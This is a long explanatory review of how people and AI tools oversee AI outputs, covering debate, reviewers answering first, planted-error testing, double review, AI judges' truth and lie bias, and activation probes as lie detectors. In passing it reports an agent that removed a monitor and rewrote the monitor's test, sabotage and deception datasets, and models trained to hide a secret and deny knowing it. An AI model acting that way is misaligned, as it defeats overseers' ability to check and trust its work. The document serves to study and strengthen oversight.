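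The experiments also differ in whether debaters can show the judge something new. In the reading experiments where debate worked well, the debaters had a passage the judge had not seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from debaters finding the relevant evidence. Quotations are especially useful if the judge can confirm they are genuine. A dishonest debater can then mislead only by quoting selectively, and the opponent can supply the quotations it left out. In a dispute about whether a proof is valid, however, the judge may have every line and still be unable to tell who is right.

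The second AI also has to be good at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues had one AI solve programming and logic problems and another criticize its solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. In three of five model combinations, adding the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3–10.0 points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and debate didn't help. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, so a developer might not need to pay for several rounds of argument.

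A debate can also go wrong when neither side is right. In earlier tests with AI judges, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse a plausible answer anyway. Human judges in most debate experiments don't face this problem, because the researchers make sure one of the two answers is correct. Outside an experiment, a judge would need the option of rejecting both answers.

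Finally, whether reviewers already know the AI's answer may matter. In a standard debate, the judge hears both answers on equal terms. Recchia's freelancers saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research, and so had an answer to confirm. Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the answer may not be enough if reviewers can guess it. For example, someone checking whether a model's statements about its own goals are true can easily predict that they will describe the model as well-behaved.

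Showing people evidence without a verdict looks promising when the answer is harder to guess. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts on cases where the AI was fairly unsure. When people saw only the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly. On cases it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Offering several answers differs from withholding the verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's top two answers clearly helped people only when the AI was right.

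## Making reviewers check, and testing whether they do

People who have seen an AI's answer tend to look for support for it, so one remedy is to have reviewers answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer. Other remedies are to make checking easier, test reviewers with planted errors, or change who reviews what. Some of these help reviewers tell false outputs from sound ones, while others mainly lead them to reject more outputs of both kinds.

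### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes someone think the problem through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

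In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's answer and an explanation straight away.

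People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that let reviewers choose their favorite interface could end up with one that makes them less careful. These designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, such people were already somewhat harder to persuade.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is not enough by itself. Jones and colleagues' students all answered before they talked to the AI, but without feedback, many of them still gave up correct answers they had been sure of. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, and they did not lean towards accepting the AI's advice. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. The physicians may have done better because they knew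 the subject.

A reviewer who answers a question before seeing the AI's answer can help locate its errors, even if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 two-choice questions, and a reviewer working alone is right on 70%, whether or not the AI is right. They will disagree on 340 questions, and the AI will be wrong on 70 of those (21%). They will agree on the other 660, and the AI will be wrong on 30 of those (5%). Further checking will find the most errors where they disagree, but the reviewer shouldn't simply overrule the AI there, because it is still right on most of those questions.

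The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the task. A reviewer can't realistically repeat a day of an agent's programming before reading its report, but could first write down which files the agent should have examined and which tests it should have run. This would take a few minutes and could expose omissions, which are hard to notice in a well-written report.

### Making checks cheap

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they might gain from it. They can accept the answer, do the task themselves, or verify the answer, perhaps using an explanation. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes verification easier, which it doesn't if reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

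The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how much people overrelied on the AI. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have found no benefit from explanations because those explanations didn't make checking much easier.

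We can put the same reasoning into a formula. A check is worth making if

P(the output is wrong) × P(the check catches it) × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an unnoticed error would take a reviewer 100 minutes to repair, and a check catches 90% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 4.5 minutes of repairs. If the AI improves and only 0.5% are wrong, it saves 27 seconds. A sensible reviewer will therefore stop making slow checks as an AI improves, unless the remaining errors take much longer to repair. Developers who want people to keep checking a reliable AI have to make the checks very quick.

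But quick checks can mislead. In Chanda and colleagues' study, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer made physicians more likely to accept that answer. A link to a source saves time, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

### Outputs that a computer can check

Some checks require no trust in the AI and little effort from the reviewer. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Such work has historically taken experts years.

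A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. Because the checker is small and people have verified it separately, a reviewer can rely on the result without understanding the proof or trusting whoever wrote it.

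Programmers could already test these libraries by fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can only find problems with the inputs it tries, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that fuzzing uses and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They address whether a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

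The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it could fail if the real system behaves differently. It also covers only the properties in the proof. For example, an image library proven never to crash could still turn every photograph upside down. People still have to judge whether a property is the one they care about. Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty, although he thinks writing down the property is much easier than proving it.

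Truth bias can affect this judgment too. A busy reviewer might read in the AI's summary that it has "proved the library secure" and not check what it proved. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor also changed the monitor's test, so a passing result no longer showed what the test was meant to show. To guard against this, people should write or approve the property to be proved before the AI starts work, and confirm afterwards that it hasn't changed.

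Most of what an AI reports can't be formally proved, but simpler automatic checks can cover some of it. For example, a program could compare the files an agent claims to have read with the agent's log, much as Smyth and colleagues did.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers may still miss errors that are easy to see if those errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

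Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for a tool among toys, birds and other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. These figures give a d′ of about 3.7 in both cases, so people were just as able to tell displays with a tool from those without. But c rises from about 0.59 to 1.37, which means they were readier to say there was no tool when tools were rare. These estimates are rough because each condition had only six or seven false alarms.

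The other half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that this remedy doesn't work for more difficult searches. An AI agent could wait a few seconds before running an approved command, so that the user could cancel it. That might catch slips, but it wouldn't help someone who had misjudged the command.

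Professionals can miss rare targets as well. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the normal workload, compared with 12% when they saw the same scans in a session where half showed cancer. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found rarity did not significantly affect accuracy.

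The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a programmer who often finds small bugs in an AI's code might overlook a deleted security monitor.

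Slowing people down doesn't seem to help much. Wolfe and colleagues later gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, which made them slower but no more accurate. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) could explain why, since a forced delay gives people more time to think about something else.

Most of this research concerns quick image searches, while reading a report is slower and takes more judgment. People may even become more suspicious as problems become rarer. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found that people became more likely to call ambiguous faces threatening, and ambiguous studies unethical, when clear cases became less common. A lack of feedback may partly explain why these results differ from those of the image searches. Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right could therefore become either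 more or less suspicious, and their employer would have to test them to find out which.

### Planting known errors

Many airports test their security staff by projecting fake weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) explain that these fake threats typically appear in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed. In the EU, screeners who miss too many fake threats must take extra training.

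An organization could similarly test reviewers of AI outputs. It could take reports that experts have thoroughly checked, add errors to some of them, such as a false claim to have run a test, and mix them all into reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers' decisions on the altered and unaltered reports would give their miss and false-alarm rates. From these, the organization could calculate d′ and c, and learn whether a reviewer needs better evidence or is too willing to accept reports.

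Planted errors would also give reviewers feedback. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, people who had seen an AI proved right became easier to mislead, and a reliable AI will usually be proved right. Occasionally missing a planted error would remind reviewers that a convincing report can be false, without the consequences of missing a real error.

Finally, planting errors raises the share of false reports that reviewers see. If 20 of 1,000 reports are false, adding 100 planted ones raises that share from 2% to about 11%. The reviewers would have 10% more to read, and somebody would have to make sure that no planted error reached a customer or a live system.

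#### How many planted errors a fair test needs

Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. When a score affects someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. According to their formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test, reaching these levels would take about 170 and 390 fake threats per screener.

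A reviewer who reads 20 AI reports a day, 3% of which contain a planted error, would need 167 working days to see 100 planted errors. An organization could measure the miss rate of a whole team much sooner, but it should be slow to judge individuals.

The screeners' scores also predicted how well they did when testers tried to smuggle real forbidden items past them. But the evidence is mixed, because an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in another. Screeners at one airport also judged about a third of the fake threats unrealistic.

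#### Whether planted errors help people find real ones

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to keep people from missing rare targets. The only one that worked was adding bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and planted extra displays with known targets among the real ones. In an experiment with 81 students, the planted displays raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, without increasing false alarms. The improvement was much clearer for the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays (70.5% to 78.9%) than for the other letter (66.9% to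 69.9%, which could be chance). Feedback improved accuracy, but the planted displays helped even without it.

Planted errors may therefore help reviewers only with similar errors. If an organization planted only wrong numbers, its reviewers might check numbers more carefully and still miss omissions. Omissions can be hard to find even for AI reviewers, which don't get bored. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

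Chen and Howe simulated breast screening in the laboratory and got less encouraging results than Becker. They compared two arrangements that gave each observer about the same amount of work. In one, two people examined every image and a third resolved disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the images the first person had flagged. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity stayed about the same.

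The difference may come from the task. Someone who looks directly at an L is unlikely to mistake it for a T, so Becker's students could search harder without raising many false alarms. A blurred spot that might be a tumor is ambiguous even to someone who looks carefully, and a doubtful claim in an AI's report is probably ambiguous in the same way. But two studies that Chen and Howe cite, one of cancer screeners and one of baggage screeners, found that short bursts in which targets were common improved sensitivity too.

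If planted errors changed only the criterion, reviewers would catch more false reports but also reject more sound ones. The trusting reviewer from the first section has a d′ of 1.28, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If planted errors moved this reviewer's criterion (c) from 0.64 to 0, the hit rate would rise to 74% and the false-alarm rate to 26%. In 1,000 reports with 20 false ones, the reviewer would catch about 5 more false reports and reject about 160 more sound ones. That might be worthwhile for code that controls a power station but not for routine summaries.

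#### Tests on the review of AI outputs

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether planting errors in people's regular work helps them catch an AI's real ones. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how often reviewers miss them, as in the trial with physicians in Pakistan and the dangerous-command test that Hyrax describes. Litvak's reviewers were AI systems, and he did not measure false alarms.

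*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and report the share that neither AI monitors nor employees caught. This would measure the whole system, including cases where a monitor fails and a person has to notice the problem unprompted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking real defects instead, along with whether a person had reviewed the work and how long each defect took to find. Planted flaws are less realistic, but a company can't count real defects it never discovers.

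Tests of this kind are overdue. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with 10 experts, who accepted fabricated cyber threat reports as often as authentic ones.

### Choosing what people review

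People can't review everything, so some developers would like to send them only the outputs that an AI is likely to have got wrong. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long documents and deception by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. About 420 people also answered, with three to five per question. They could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

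The researchers left out one set of questions that was too easy for the AI and used part of the rest to decide when to trust the AI and when to trust people. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

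One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Still, always picking the right answer when the two disagreed could have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to when to trust people instead. On questions about deception, it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. A company that sent people only the transcripts its AI was unsure about would therefore catch no more of the AI's mistakes about deception than if it chose transcripts at random.

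#### Help with the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on questions the AI got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

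In the second, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the others to people, and then combined the answers. On long documents, accuracy was 25 points higher than when people worked alone. But people received only 0.5% of those smaller questions, and the final score was the same as the AI's, so the improvement was not evidence of good teamwork.

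When the AI split the task, the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception transcripts in this part of the test, although a majority of unaided people had judged 9 of them correctly. The AI had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks covered whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. Guessing would have scored much better on these yes-or-no questions, so the combined answers probably often failed to address the question.

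#### People judging AI deception

The three deception datasets show more directly how well people judge AI behavior. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may try to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for wrong answers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office task and may also secretly carry out a harmful one. People read a transcript that left out the AI's private reasoning and said whether its behavior was suspicious.

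Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Calling every transcript suspicious would be right about two thirds of the time, because about two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive.

| Dataset | Deceptive and control transcripts | Calling all suspicious | People, majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64 and 36 | 64% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67 and 33 | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
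| SHADE-Arena | 71 and 35 | 67% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

People did well on Hidden Agenda, where an odd request or a strange link can give the AI away. The researchers also had a different model write most of each control conversation, which might have given people other clues. On Web of Lies, people scored 73.3%, which is not clearly better than they would have done by calling every transcript suspicious.

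The SHADE-Arena result suggests a strong truth bias. We can't calculate the exact hit rate from overall accuracy, but if the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, and people were no worse than guessing at telling sabotage transcripts from control transcripts, they caught between 14% and 27% of the sabotage. They did this badly even though the question raised the possibility of suspicious behavior. However, some control transcripts may include failed attempts at sabotage, because the researchers counted only successful ones as deceptive. People who flagged such an attempt would have been marked wrong.

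The participants were not security experts, and experts might do much better. For now, the results suggest that companies should have people review some transcripts at random, as well as those that look doubtful. If 2% of outputs are false, a reviewer who catches every false output they see would have to examine 149 outputs chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who misses half would need 299.

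### Paying people to find errors

Payment can make reviewers work harder, which should reduce misses without adding false alarms, or it can just make them more suspicious, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher payment for correct answers reduced overreliance. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but when rewards and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Payment is also of limited help when people don't know how to check. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers when they stood to earn $15 for each right one.

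The behavior a company rewards matters as much as the size of the reward. Suppose 2% of reports are false and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.28 earns a fixed amount for each correct decision. The reviewer would earn the most by accepting almost every report, which would mean catching fewer than 1% of the false ones. For a neutral criterion (c = 0) to pay best, a miss would have to cost the reviewer 49 times as much as a false alarm, because sound reports are 49 times as common as false ones.

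Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to how many fake threats they find. That encourages vigilance, but screeners paid only for hits have a reason to flag a threat whenever they are in doubt. A company that reviews AI outputs could avoid this by planting reports it knows to be sound as well as false ones, and basing pay on how accurately reviewers judge both.

### Adding a second reviewer

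The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the trusting reviewer again, with 20 false reports in 1,000, on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule for rejecting a report | False reports missed | Sound reports rejected | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 98 | 1,000 |
| Either of two reviewers can reject | 5 | 186 | 2,000 |
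| Both reviewers must reject | 15 | 10 | 2,000 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 10 | 27 | 2,186 |

Letting either reviewer reject halves the misses and nearly doubles the false alarms. A third reviewer leaves misses unchanged in this example but greatly reduces false alarms. All three rules raise d′ from 1.28 to between about 1.5 and 1.9, so the second reviewer makes the system better at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, rather than only changing how readily it rejects outputs.

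These benefits depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes misses caused by bad luck from misses caused by something about the image that makes the target hard to find. If someone has a 30% chance of missing a target through bad luck, the chance of missing it twice is 9%. If the target itself is hard to find, a second look will probably fail too. Wolfe et al. (2024) found that misses in their letter searches were mostly bad luck, which suggests that a second reader could help. Yet in Wolfe's earlier work on rare targets, when one person missed a target, their partner tended to miss it as well. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive.

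Two people who read the same persuasive report may well make the same mistake. In Xu and colleagues' data, individuals and the majority vote both judged 73.3% of the Web of Lies transcripts correctly. If three people's mistakes had been independent and all transcripts equally hard, the vote would have been right about 82% of the time. On SHADE-Arena, voting lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.8% to 42.2%, because most people were wrong about the same transcripts. Giving reviewers different evidence might make their mistakes less alike. For example, one could read the agent's report while the other reads only its log and writes down what the agent did.

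## AI judges and lie detectors as aids to reviewers

The second reviewer could also be an AI. Some organizations have one language model check another's work, and researchers have built lie detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's text or internal activity. These tools could read every report without tiring. They would help less if they shared people's truth bias or if people ignored their warnings.

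### Whether AI judges have a truth bias

Early language models judged messages honest more often than people did. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) asked people and models whether messages were honest, varying the wording of the question. People judged 59–64% of the messages honest, and the models 67–99%. When nobody asked about honesty, GPT-4's responses showed no suspicion of deception, much like those of the people in Clare's experiment.

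Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, had eight newer models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and collected 4,800 judgments. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, judged 59% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for other models. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models still have more truth bias than people, but 59% is at the bottom of the range Markowitz and Hancock found for people. Reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged 79% of the reviews honest, compared with 55% for the company's V3, which does not reason first.

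The wording of the question mattered a lot for some models. We can calculate both error rates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its accuracy and the share of reviews it judged honest.

| What the question said | Fake reviews caught | Genuine reviews rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 53% | 14% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| The text might be deceptive or truthful | about 81% | about 62% | 0.57 | −0.58 |
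| Half of the texts are deceptive | 74% | 48% | 0.69 | −0.30 |

One sentence about possible deception made a trusting AI judge suspicious, and also seems to have made it worse at telling fake reviews from genuine ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was strongly biased the other way. Across the three wordings, it correctly classified 98% of genuine reviews but only 16% of fake ones. Its d′ was about 1.07, close to Sonnet's best, so it could tell the reviews apart fairly well but rarely called one fake. A developer who saw only its 57% accuracy might look for a more capable model, when lowering the threshold for calling a review fake could be enough. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 74.5% accuracy and almost no bias on the second wording. The reviews have been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on them.

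Some AI judges have a lie bias. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people in 12 studies. The model judged 71.7% of messages honest when people talked about their friends, but it judged more than three quarters of people to be lying when interviewers questioned them about cheating. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the AI correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

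These two rates give a d′ of 0.21 and a c of −0.97. Bond and DePaulo's human judges had almost the same d′ but a positive c, so the AI model was about as bad as people at telling lies from truths, but it leaned toward disbelieving speakers rather than believing them. In a set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the AI model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. The Park–Levine model predicts this for a judge that accuses most people when few of them are lying.

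The simplest explanation for these conflicting results is that AI judges have an unstable criterion. If a message gives little evidence of its honesty, the judge has to guess, and the setting or the wording of the question can shift that guess toward honest or dishonest. Street's account of human lie detection is similar, although people's criteria seem to vary much less.

More recent results support this explanation. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and people's opinions of their friends. The models judged every statement seven times, each time with instructions based on a different theory of deception. They then repeated this with relevant passages from the literature on each theory, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

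On average, the models were 54.6% accurate and judged 58.3% of the statements honest, which is close to the figures for people in the meta-analysis. But the share judged honest ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the theory. The lowest figure came from the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others could check, and the highest came from Levine's own truth-default theory. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%, and the extra passages did not improve it. Markowitz and Levine say that a theory gave the models a decision rule but no better evidence about the message.

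An organization therefore can't assume that an AI judge is trusting or suspicious in general. It would have to measure both error rates with the model, instructions and kind of material it plans to use, and measure them again whenever one of these changes.

### AI judges that can see the evidence

In these experiments the models judged people's statements and had nothing to check them against. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges both an AI assistant's recommendations and evidence to check them against. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The judge saw four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which was either right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. When the recommendation was wrong, one excerpt always revealed the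 error, for example through a customer's complaint about an $80 meal.

Chen and colleagues varied how much the assistant said about its own checking. Its answers ranged from the recommendation alone to a description of eight steps, with a claim that it had rechecked the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. The researchers worried that such accounts would lead AI judges to accept wrong recommendations, as a polished report might lead a person to do.

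The most elaborate account did not make the AI judges accept more wrong recommendations. Across five models and 4,551 judgments, the judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when there was no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. In 98% of these cases they named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

Longer accounts made some judges reject correct recommendations more often. The effect was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, whose false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The table also covers a version of the test that labeled each excerpt with the restaurant it was about.

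| Correct recommendations rejected | No account, no labels | Longest account, no labels | No account, labels | Longest account, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases that could be due to chance. Across all five models, c (response bias) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ (the ability to tell cases apart) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The longer accounts made the judges more suspicious, the opposite of what we would expect from truth bias, without making them worse at telling cases apart.

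Some of the suspicion was reasonable. Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. A careful person might have withheld approval for the same reason. Labels eliminated this complaint, but the three models in the table still produced more false alarms as the accounts got longer. In many of the remaining cases, the judge treated a requirement as unmet when no review had confirmed it.

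The judges' stated confidence did not always help identify these mistakes. Gemma 3's confidence was 15.7 points lower, out of 100, when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next the difference was only half a point, so an organization could not have filtered out that model's wrong rejections by ignoring those with low confidence.

Chen and colleagues did not test concealed errors. The judges could always see the evidence against a wrong recommendation, and they found it so easily that the experiment was unlikely to reveal a modest loss of sensitivity. An agent that claims to have run tests it never ran is harder to catch, because the judge may have only the agent's account to go on. If that account is long and detailed, it could well mislead an AI judge.

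False alarms matter a great deal if people have to review them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are false and an AI judge rejects all 20. If it also rejects 30% of the sound reports, people must review 314 reports, which saves about two thirds of the work. If it rejects 96% of the sound ones, they must review 961. Chen and colleagues suggest labeling the evidence, and shortening or removing the assistant's account before a susceptible judge sees it.

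### Lie detectors that read a model's activations

A judge that reads text can be misled by what the text says. A probe instead reads the model's activations, like the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave used in training. The hope is that a model that is lying has different activations from one that is not, even if its words are equally convincing. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes in the following way:

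1. They took about 200 factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They fed each statement to the model as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
2. They recorded the activations in one layer of the model for each word or piece of a word. They left out the last five pieces, so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true.
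3. They averaged the activations over the answer and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each activation a weight, to predict which instruction the model had received.
4. They applied the formula to new answers. A high score means that the activations resemble those that followed the instruction to be deceptive.

A probe has a criterion, as a human reviewer does, because whoever uses it has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUC therefore measures sensitivity, and under the usual assumptions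 a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. That would still be useful, because in 1,000 answers with 20 lies, it would catch about 15 and wrongly flag about 10 honest answers.

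The accuracy of lie detectors depends heavily on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on a set of questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

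The instructions used in training made the most difference, accounting for 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. The best all-purpose pair of instructions raised the average AUC to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results. Their tests on artificial data suggest that choosing a probe in advance can also work when the type of deception is known. But someone who expected concealment would have the wrong probe if the deception turned out to be flattery.

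Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether lie detectors still work when a model has learned to lie in training. They first told 31 models to lie and tried four detectors: two probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that read the subject model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models.

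They then trained 13 models to keep a secret. One model's secret was that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it replied that it had no information. Its written reasoning identified the user as a woman and included a decision to deny knowing this.

On these models, the balanced accuracy of the detectors that did not read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models that stated their secrets in their reasoning. Suppose a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 classified 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers correctly. In 1,000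 answers with 20 lies, it would catch 13 lies and wrongly flag 343 honest answers.

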